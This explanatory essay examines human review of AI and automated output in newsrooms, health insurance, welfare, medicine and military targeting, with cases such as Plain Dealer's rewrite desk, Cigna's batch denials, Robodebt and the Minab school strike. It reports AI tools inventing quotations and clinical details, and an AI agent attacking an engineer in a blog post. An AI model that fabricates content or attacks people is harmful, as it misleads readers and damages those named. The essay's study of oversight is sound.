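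A newsroom with a reliable tool could reasonably choose a smaller programme and, if the tool fails, hold back briefs that accuse anyone until it works again. A benefits office cannot wait, so it has a much stronger reason to pay for a guaranteed minimum of skill.

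## How newsrooms apply human review, and what happens to editorial competence

Newsrooms published automated text for years before language models arrived, often without anyone reading each item first. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began generating short reports on company earnings from financial data. For the first few months, staff checked every report and passed any errors to the software's developers. After that, journalists moved from reviewing each report before publication (in the loop) to overseeing the system (over the loop), and AP covered more than 3,000 companies a quarter, up from about 300.

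This was reasonable because the software filled in templates. A template might begin "Profit rose to" and add a figure from the company's accounts, with a rule that changes "rose" to "fell" if last year's figure was higher. Someone who has checked the rule knows what it will produce for every company. If a report is wrong, either a rule or the data is wrong, and correcting a rule prevents the same error in later reports.

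Bad data can still get through. In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times*'s Quakebot, a program that turns US Geological Survey notices into short reports, announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. Someone correcting the old earthquake's location had set off a new notice, which gave the year as 2025. An editor would probably have noticed a date eight years in the future, but a rule rejecting future dates would have worked just as well.

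Language models produce text without any such rule for a person to check. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska (2025), in *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast rule-based automation, which follows predefined commands, with generative models, whose output is harder to verify because the models are opaque. They add that a model without specific instructions tends to produce an average answer, which may leave out minority views. A model that handled one press release correctly may add a false detail to the next, so somebody has to read each item and check the emphasis and quotations as well as the figures.

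### Who checks what, and when

Newsroom AI policies commonly call for human supervision and for people to verify AI output, but few give concrete steps for doing this or a way to enforce it. Some permit "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining either word. These findings come from *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review by the American research centre CNTI that draws on three studies covering 97 policies.

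The organisations below have been more specific, though their rules date from different years and concern different tasks.

| Organisation | What AI does | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AP, 2023 guidance | Supplies unvetted source material, not publishable text | The journalist, before using any of it |
| BBC, 2025 pilot | Summarises articles in bullet points | A journalist reviews and edits each summary before publication |
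| Express, a German tabloid | Drafts most of some articles | The editorial team, with the responsible editor's name under the article |
| Rappler, a Philippine news site | Summarises an article when a reader clicks a button | A notice warns the reader that the summary may contain errors |
| The Plain Dealer, Cleveland | Drafts articles from reporters' notes | A rewrite editor, then the reporter, before publication |

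Of the three newsrooms, AP requires the earliest check of AI output. Its journalists must treat the output like an anonymous tip and confirm it before it enters their drafts. At the BBC, the journalist first sees the AI's work as a finished summary. Rappler's arrangement, which Simon describes in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, leaves the checking to readers.

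The BBC also has a responsible-AI team, but does not send every decision to it. James Fletcher, who leads the team, told the Reuters Institute that thousands of BBC staff make fairly risky editorial decisions each day, mostly by themselves, and that he wants AI governance to work the same way. This avoids a bottleneck, but relies on each person's judgement. At the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, the head of AI is also worried about outside AI systems that take the magazine's articles apart, reassemble them and put its name on the result, which no editor can review.

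Journalists also have to know about a rule to follow it. In a survey of more than 400 journalists cited in *What newsroom leaders say matters most in AI adoption* (Patterson, 2026), 36 percent did not know whether their organisation had an AI policy. Claudia Báez, a member of the CNTI group, describes Latin American newsrooms where a policy exists on paper but journalists use personal AI accounts without oversight. At the Colombian newspaper *El Espectador*, AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

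### The Plain Dealer's rewrite desk

The Plain Dealer's routine is unusually well documented because its editor, Chris Quinn, promotes it and some of his staff object to it. The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, according to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026). In January 2026, Quinn opened an AI "rewrite desk", named after the desks where writers once turned reporters' phoned-in notes into articles. It mostly handles short, simple stories from three suburban counties that the paper had largely stopped covering.

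An article passes through four stages:

1. The reporter gathers the facts and types up her notes and quotations. For the simplest stories, she forwards a press release.
2. The rewrite editor prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn the material into a full draft.
3. The rewrite editor checks and edits the draft.
4. The reporter reads it, makes any changes and approves it for publication.

The reporter's final check is the strongest part of the design because she heard the person speak, while the rewrite editor can only compare a quotation with the notes. *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that the model gets quotations wrong more often than anything else. If the reporter only forwarded a press release, she knows no more about the story than the rewrite editor does, and her check adds less.

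Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, says that errors turn up but none has reached publication. She can only know about errors that somebody noticed. One journalist told the *Post* that the AI-written stories get minimal checking, despite the paper's claims. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every one. Planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many are caught would show whose account is closer to the truth.

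Quinn says that taking writing away from reporters gives each of them an extra workday a week for interviews and meeting sources. He also told the *Post* that the paper now expects these reporters to file four stories a day. At 16 to 20 stories a week, saving eight hours means saving 24 to 30 minutes per story. A short article might take about that long to write, so his claim is plausible.

But the saving excludes the time of the rewrite editor, who works full time. If each reporter gains one day a week and the editor spends five, the desk saves staff time overall only if it serves more than five reporters or the editor also does work another editor would otherwise have done. Atassi also says that reporters produce as many stories as before, which is hard to reconcile with a new expectation of four a day.

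In Quinn's newsroom, extra production had already used up the savings from earlier AI tools, which found stories and helped with first drafts. According to CJR, the tools generated so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

Reporter Hannah Drown supports the new arrangement. She still outlines her stories and decides what the news is, and has used the time saved to interview farmers at their kitchen tables about a proposed land deal. Other current and former staff spoke to the *Post* anonymously. One feared that the paper would become a "content farm" and that younger journalists would lose on-the-job training. Another's annual review had criticised them for using AI too little. A reporter who knows that her manager counts AI use has a reason to accept a weak draft rather than write the story herself.

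The newspaper discloses less about its use of AI when the reporter contributes more. She shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk" if she only forwarded a document, but hers is the only name if she supplied real reporting. Quinn compares AI to Excel, which newspapers never disclosed using, but Excel, unlike AI, is not used to decide which fact comes first in a story.

### How much one person can check

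At the American business magazine *Fortune*, editor Nick Lichtenberg uses AI to gather quotations and statistics and to summarise documents such as bank research notes. In an interview with Simon and Adami, *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, he describes himself as the last person to judge every word. He switches quickly between documents to check numbers and quotations. He says the pace is not new to him, because he edited dozens of stories and checked hundreds of statistics a day before AI existed. He admits that he sometimes gets mentally tired, and that he has had what some researchers call "AI brain fry", a fatigue from monitoring several AI outputs at once.

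Lichtenberg may well be good at this, but by his description, one person directs the tool, shapes the article and checks it. The Plain Dealer divides this work between two people, so one can notice what the other overlooked. When Lichtenberg is tired, both the writing and the checking suffer.

Quartz, another business site, has gone much further. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that one writer was producing more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story, including choosing the subject, prompting the model and reading the result. Even if the writer spent all of that time checking, it would be less than half as long as a 20-minute fact-check.

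The Indian site Scroll capped its staff's review of AI-assisted copy because the checking was tiring them. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI product, told the Reuters Institute that editors go over such copy with a "fine-tooth comb" even where they would have been comfortable publishing similar text from a colleague. With a cap, the time available for review limits how much AI-assisted text the site can publish. For example, an editor with five hours for checking who spends 20 minutes on each draft can review 15 drafts. To protect readers, Scroll would have to hold the sixteenth or have a reporter write the story, rather than publish the draft unreviewed.

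Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute, argues that this conflict is inherent in human review. Newsrooms adopt AI to do more with fewer people, and requiring a person to approve every item cancels much of that gain. He also expects that tired or hurried journalists will rubber-stamp drafts. He doubts that review will earn much trust, since only a third of people in a six-country survey thought journalists always or often check AI output. Simon still considers review necessary, and compares it to an airbag, which helps in a crash but cannot replace the brakes.

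His first objection applies fully to a site that uses AI to publish 50 stories a day. Quinn told CJR that the Plain Dealer's aim is more reporting, not more stories. If he means that, the objection is weaker against the paper, because a newsroom can find time to check everything if it doesn't also try to publish much more.

Reviewers who read one item at a time can't detect some errors, however long they spend. Fletcher gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which a reviewer could notice by comparing 10,000 articles but not by reading one. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, therefore wants people to look for patterns across the whole output as well as approve single articles.

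### The checks that were missing

The best-known early failure was at CNET, an American technology site. In January 2023 it announced that it had corrected 41 of the 77 AI-written personal finance articles it had published. One gave the interest earned in a year on $10,000 at 3 percent as $10,300, when the right answer is $300. CNET had assigned editors to the articles, but evidently none of them had redone the calculation.

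In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that none of its own editors had worked on. An outside syndicate supplied the pages, which a freelancer had compiled using AI. Ten of the 15 books on the recommended reading list did not exist. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same list. The head of the *Sun-Times*'s parent organisation apologised for what Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, calls a litany of human errors. Everyone involved could assume that someone else had checked the list, although searching for 15 book titles takes only a few minutes.

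The common failure in 2026 was the invented quotation. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had attacked a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh, in a blog post. The article included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. He pointed this out, according to Futurism, and the site retracted the article and dismissed the reporter. Ars Technica's policy required staff to label AI-generated material, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* notes, but that rule could not have helped an editor who did not know the quotations came from AI.

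Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, was a fellow in journalism and society at the European publisher Mediahuis. In March *NRC* reported invented quotations in 15 of 53 articles he had written, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements. He had asked AI tools to summarise long reports and then worked from the summaries. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that he had repeatedly warned colleagues about this mistake. He had learned the previous year that two of his articles contained such quotations, and left them uncorrected. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, but one of the people he misquoted writes in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that there was no original statement to paraphrase.

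On 14 April the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The remark was a summary of his views that an AI tool had "rendered as a quotation", according to the editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026). The editors added that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* recounts that the quotation ran in print and stayed online until 1 May.

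An editor who checked only whether the quotation sounded like Poilievre would have let it through, because the tool had summarised his views. Experienced editors often use plausibility to decide what to check, but it is a poor guide when a system is good at producing plausible text. The check that works is for someone to open the speech or recording and find the exact words, which is almost mechanical. If the source is a document, a computer can do the search.

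Even repeated rounds of ordinary editing can miss a false quotation if nobody checks the source. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

These cases also show a weakness in rules that require a human to review AI output before publication. Vandermeersch and the *Times* reporter had used AI for research, before writing the drafts their editors would see. To an editor, each draft was a colleague's work, with quotations of the kind newspapers usually take on trust. In each case, only the writer knew there was AI output to review. AP's rule fits this situation better than a check at the end because it applies as soon as the output appears.

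In several cases, outsiders found the error. Shambaugh recognised that he had not said the words attributed to him, a freelancer exposed Vandermeersch, and a reader appears to have questioned the Poilievre quotation within a day. In 2024 a rival paper caught a new reporter at Wyoming's *Cody Enterprise*, and the *Enterprise*'s editors then found AI-generated quotations in seven of his stories, according to Fortune (2024).

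In May 2026, the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* published an article about drinking water that contained invented quotations, passages and people. It suspended the journalist, then had an outside consultant examine everything else the journalist had written since January. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the consultant found no more errors of this kind, only small mistakes unrelated to AI in four articles. The journalist returned to work. An audit like this costs money, but it can help editors determine whether an error was isolated or part of a pattern.

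Like the tally of court cases with invented citations, the running list of newsroom mistakes in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) gives no error rate. It probably over-represents invented quotations, because a misquoted person has a reason to complain, while there may be nobody who knows enough to object when an article leaves out the most important question.

### What editors and reporters need to be good at

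Editorial competence has at least four parts. On the Plain Dealer's rewrite desk, different people, or nobody, exercise each of them.

| Skill | What it involves | Who exercises it on the rewrite desk |
|---|---|---|
| News judgement | Deciding what matters in a set of facts | The reporter, if she outlines the story as Drown does |
| Source checking | Deciding whom to believe and confirming what they say | The reporter |
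| Structuring an account | Putting facts in an order that shows how they are connected | The model, with changes by the rewrite editor |
| Spotting what is absent | Noticing the question that nobody has answered | Whoever happens to notice |

The strongest argument for having reporters write their own stories concerns the last two rows of the table. Suppose a reporter has notes from a meeting where the council voted to close a library. If she writes the story herself, she has to say when the library will close and what will happen to the people who use it. If her notes don't cover the second point, she phones the council. If she sends the notes to the rewrite desk instead, the model can produce a smooth article that leaves it out. The rewrite editor sees no error, and the reporter finds everything from her notes in the draft.

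In the newsletter Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This*, a veteran who started in 1985 says AI has robbed reporters of at least half the job. Quinn calls the same jobs "100 percent reporting". They disagree about whether writing is part of finding things out or only a way to deliver what the reporter already knows.

Quinn's view has some historical support. Reporters on the old rewrite system also phoned in facts for someone else to turn into an article, and nobody concluded that they could not report. But the person taking the call would ask for missing details, such as how to spell a name, what time a fire started or why a door was locked. Nothing comparable prompts a model to stop and ask when it is told to write an article from a page of notes. The paper's job advertisement, MLive Media Group's *AI Rewrite Specialist*, does call for the specialist to work closely with reporters to understand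 each story. An easy improvement would be to have the model list unanswered questions before drafting, and to have the reporter answer them, though she would still get less practice at finding the questions herself.

The case for freed time rests on the first two rows. A reporter who spends a day a week meeting police chiefs and farmers gets practice in judging sources and hears about stories that no document contains. Lichtenberg likewise says that AI has led him towards original reporting, because the tools can only draw on what already exists. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, told the *Post* that AI tools are weak at judging a source's credibility and at understanding what matters to a community. If he is right, Quinn is keeping his reporters on the work where they add the most.

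Whether newsrooms use freed time this way is less certain. In a survey of British journalists that Simon and Adami mention, more frequent AI users were more likely to feel that they spent too much time on low-level tasks. This counts against the assumption that automation reliably leaves journalists with the interesting work, though it doesn't show that AI created the low-level tasks, since people with dull work may be keener to automate it. Lichtenberg saw a mixed result in an earlier job at Bloomberg, where staff used to spend about five seconds finding the earnings figure in a company announcement. Software cut this to a millisecond, and the staff moved on to what he calls back-reading the robot and finding further information.

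Both sides can be right, since field reporting and writing exercise different skills. But this is a problem for a newsroom that relies on review, because the reviewer of an AI draft most needs the two skills that writing exercises. She has to notice that the third paragraph should have come first, and that nobody has asked what happens to the library's users.

Journalists can also lose these skills more slowly. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) divide editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, the standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the result. They argue that editorial judgement moves to language models without anyone adopting a policy to move it. A reporter who approves the opening paragraph of a model's draft each day keeps the right to change it, but after a year she may rarely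 think of an alternative.

### Where new journalists learn

The Plain Dealer's current reviewers learned their trade by writing. Atassi joined as an intern two decades ago, and the advertisement for the rewrite job asked for at least five years' experience and called it "not an entry-level position". The paper therefore relies on skills that its new routine may not produce, much as the automated plants Bainbridge described relied on former manual operators.

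Beginners traditionally learned on the kind of short news stories the desk now handles. A council report or a press release is simple enough for a novice, and an editor can mark it up in ten minutes. Quinn's best-known critic on this point was a recent graduate who withdrew from a reporting fellowship after learning that it involved no writing. Quinn wrote a column that took the withdrawal as proof that journalism schools are out of touch. Kennedy (2026) disputes the column in *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*.

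Quinn has since suggested giving the rewrite job to recent college graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. This looks unwise as a way to catch errors, because a reviewer with no experience would replace one with five years of it. It could work as training under certain conditions. Reading many drafts beside the original notes might teach structure quickly if an experienced editor explained what was wrong with the drafts. A beginner could also write her own opening paragraph before seeing the model's, then compare the two. If she only approved drafts, she would be like the programmers who had a chatbot do the work and then scored worst on the quiz.

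When a newsroom saves money by not training beginners, other newsrooms can suffer too. Patterson and a colleague interviewed leaders of 12 Canadian news organisations, who put curiosity, judgement, interviewing and building sources ahead of AI expertise. It is sensible for each organisation to look for people who already have these skills, but somebody has to pay beginners while they write slowly and badly. A newsroom that stops doing so can hire from those that continue, but if most stop, there will be fewer capable reviewers to hire. AI courses don't replace this experience. The Canadian broadcaster CBC set out to give every employee a full day of AI training, which may help them use the tools but cannot teach what they would learn from a year of writing council reports.

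### Two ways to divide the work

Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who founded a media research lab at the Nordic publisher Schibsted, objects to the assumption that people belong at the end of the process, approving what machines make. Stenbom Swedling's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* describes two ways to cover company earnings with AI agents. In the machine-centric design, agents collect the filings, write the articles and distribute them immediately, and journalists are there mainly to take the blame if something goes wrong. In the human-centric design, agents write the basic reports, flag unusual patterns and suggest connections. Reporters then decide what is significant, interview people and investigate.

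She believes many newsrooms intend the second but are building the first, because managers design the work around speed and volume and then fit people in. She argues against relying on approval partly because nobody can check a text that software assembles separately for each reader, so the journalist becomes a moral crumple zone. She doesn't recommend going back to human-only journalism, which she expects would become a premium product for people who can afford it.

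The distinction is useful, though no experiment has compared the two designs, and one newsroom can contain both. When Drown sits at a farmer's kitchen table, she is doing the human part of the second design. If her quota of four stories a day leaves her approving drafts of press releases, her work is close to the first. The second, human-centric design gives experienced journalists better work, but its agents still write the routine reports, which leaves open how beginners would become competent.

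### What newsrooms measure

Efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success in a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, cited by the Reuters Institute, with 42 percent reporting time saved. Quinn points to more than 10 million page views in a year for articles that AI made from his reporters' podcasts. When his paper introduced AI-generated videos in April 2026, he wrote that the measure of success was "whether people watch them", according to Mahadevan and Holan. These measures don't show whether editors are becoming worse at finding errors.

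There is no direct evidence on how AI affects editors' skills. No study appears to have tested the same editors without AI before and after their newsroom adopted it. The CNTI review of 30 research articles calls for studies of a more basic question, how newsrooms carry out their AI guidelines in daily work. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of Nigeria's Media Trust Group, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in his newsroom are not thinking much. This is one manager's impression, and he has no earlier test results to compare it with. The experiments on programmers and physicians make a loss of skill plausible, but their tasks differ from editing.

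The Plain Dealer would be a good place to test whether reporters who stop writing become worse at noticing missing facts, since some of its reporters hand over their writing while others still do it themselves. An editor could take the notes for ten old stories, remove one essential fact from each, and ask both groups what is missing. Planting false statements would test fact-checking instead. Repeating the exercise with new stories every six months would show whether the groups' results diverge. Because the newspaper did not choose at random which reporters hand over their writing, the first round would need to happen as early as possible, before those reporters have lost much practice.

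## Human approval in medicine, public benefits, insurance and military targeting

An unpaid medical bill, a false debt or a missile strike is harder to undo than most newspaper errors, so insurers, benefits offices, hospitals and armies often require a qualified person to first approve decisions that could lead to them. To do this properly, that person needs time, information to check the output against, authority to refuse, and enough skill to recognise an error.

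### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It lists the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each test or treatment. If a claim's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial, and one of Cigna's medical directors, a physician, signs the denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors had used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

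A single medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Cigna's target for a different kind of review, the advance approval of expensive treatment, was four minutes per case, and some of its doctors complained that this was too short to do a good job, according to a later ProPublica article republished by the campaign group PNHP. At that pace, the 121,000 denials would have taken about four years of full-time work.

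A slower review would have defeated the system's purpose. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial costs a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so a review costing $200 would have turned the saving into a loss.

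Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

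Cigna has a reasonable argument that some claims need no further reading, such as when a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one. But Cigna was denying claims on the grounds that the tests were not "medically necessary", which can depend on the patient. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender. If they are right, the directors lacked information as well as time, and spending longer on the two codes would not have told them why the patient's doctor had ordered the test.

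Appeals corrected few of these decisions, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

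Patients have sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that one had. The judge rejected the reading that an algorithm can make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicts with the plain language of the promise. California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients allege, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

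At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how long the reviews took. The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. A denial can therefore be correct under the plan even if the insurer broke its promise about who would make the decision.

The case is moving slowly. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, two of the original six plaintiffs remain, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

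### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. State law already required a licensed professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. The act adds that software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds, and it requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A medical director who saw only a procedure code and a diagnosis code could not meet that requirement.

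The act covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". That wording matters because Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an algorithm.

Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, wholly or in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule comes closer to addressing automation bias, although one could rarely tell from an insurer's records whether a director's judgement was independent.

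These laws generally let insurers approve care automatically. It is sensible to focus human review on denials, because a wrongful denial harms the patient, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. But California's law sets no minimum review time, so a director could spend ten seconds on each file and claim to have considered it. Federal law also generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

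### Polish job centres and Robodebt

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk recorded 24 pieces of information, some from an interview, and the computer assigned a profile that determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little.

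Every case had a human reviewer, a clerk who could change the profile. Clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to official figures cited by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Researchers who studied the system pointed to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective as reasons clerks rarely made changes.

Spatola describes experiments that suggest a further reason. People relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A clerk who checked scores carefully in the first month might have stopped by the second year.

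Rare overrides do not by themselves prove rubber-stamping, and they may understate the clerks' influence. The clerks recorded the interview answers, so a clerk who wanted to help the person being interviewed could have chosen answers to produce a particular profile.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes the human reviewer. The benefits agency compared people's yearly income from tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and then correctly reported no income for 13 fortnights. The system could spread her earnings evenly over the year, attribute A$1,000 to each fortnight on benefits, and calculate that she owed money.

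Caseworkers had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated system was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. People had to correct the figures themselves. If they did not respond or could not find old payslips, the agency often relied on the average. The agency unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people.

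A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in 2023. A caseworker with payslips could have seen that many of the debts were false, but checking the calculation alone would not have revealed this, because the system had divided correctly.

Some staff recognised the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the agency was pursuing people for money they did not owe. She had the information and skill that a good reviewer needs, but no authority to change the method.

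### Doctors who sign AI drafts

At Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in the Chicago area, an AI model drafts a report from an X-ray, and a radiologist examines the image, edits the draft and signs it. This arrangement appears to work. Jonathan Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists averaged 160 seconds per report with the drafts and 189 without them, a saving of 15.5 percent. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in accuracy between those written with and without AI.

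The comparison covered almost 24,000 X-rays but was not randomised, and a review of 800 reports could easily miss an increase in serious errors from 1 to 2 percent. But the radiologists had everything a reviewer needs. They had the image on the screen, the training to read it and the freedom to rewrite anything, and they still spent more than two and a half minutes on each report.

AI tools that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note are harder to check. In 2025, Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 450 such notes sentence by sentence. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47 percent of sentences, and 44 percent of these inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if the inventions were spread evenly, about one note in six would contain a serious one. The tests included experimental settings that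 a clinic might never use, and the models are now old, so current tools may well do better.

The notes also left out 3.45 percent of what was said in the consultations. The doctor is well placed to notice such omissions because she was in the room, but less so if she signs 20 notes at the end of the day.

In a 2025 simulation, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. They missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four.

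The reviewers sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged. They missed about 67 percent of the errors, so they must have edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those drafts as carefully reviewed.

The physicians had the skill and authority to correct the replies, but no real patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual. In a busy clinic, though, they might have had less time. The simulation and the X-ray study used different tasks and measures, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a doctor's approval is a better safeguard when she has the evidence in front of her.

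### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

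The directive does not say what level of human judgement is appropriate. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that this depends on the weapon, the setting and the task, and that human judgement need not mean manual control. A ship's commander can exercise judgement by switching on a system that shoots down incoming missiles, even though nobody approves each shot. The policy therefore does not require a human in the loop, although most new autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

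The flexibility is defensible for missile defence, where a ship could be sunk while its crew waits for approval. But the directive covers weapons, not software that recommends targets to people. An officer who approves a target from a computer's list and then orders a missile strike has clearly judged whether to use force, though the directive does not ensure that the officer has been told what is in the targeted building.

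### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to about 180, including at least 123 children.

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, acknowledged that AI tools were used to help pick targets but insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to the aggregator Particle News.

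The approvers seem to have had bad information. Particle News, citing CNN, says a military intelligence database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school since at least 2016. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying it as a school. An officer who checked the proposed target against that database would have found a match. A second approver using the same record would have added little, but an automatic comparison with public maps might have revealed the discrepancy.

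People familiar with the events disagree about the part AI played. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Former military officials and others gave a similar account in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). By September, Bloomberg was reporting that an unreleased Pentagon review had found that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. This account of Bloomberg's reporting comes from the newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), whose headline overstates the review's findings.

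These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Over-relying on AI is a human error, and the wrong database entry could have misled people even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the US government blamed a faulty method of locating the target and databases that did not show the embassy's new address. At Minab, AI may have changed how much checking took place before someone approved the target. According to the newsletter, the military relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

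Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in a narrow sense, since software can work as designed and still pass on an old record. Palantir now emphasises civilian protection when promoting its software, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), but there is little evidence of such a benefit. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, though this does not prove the software caused it.

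It is also unclear how long anyone spent on the school. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day. Nine hundred strikes in 12 hours averages one every 48 seconds, but many officers can work at once, and planners may have chosen some targets months earlier.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. As of July, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Lawmakers said a general from outside the regional command had submitted a first version in April and the command had held on to it, according to the television station KEYT. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays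 a Bloomberg story, reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in October that the report would stay unpublished until after the November elections at the earliest. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

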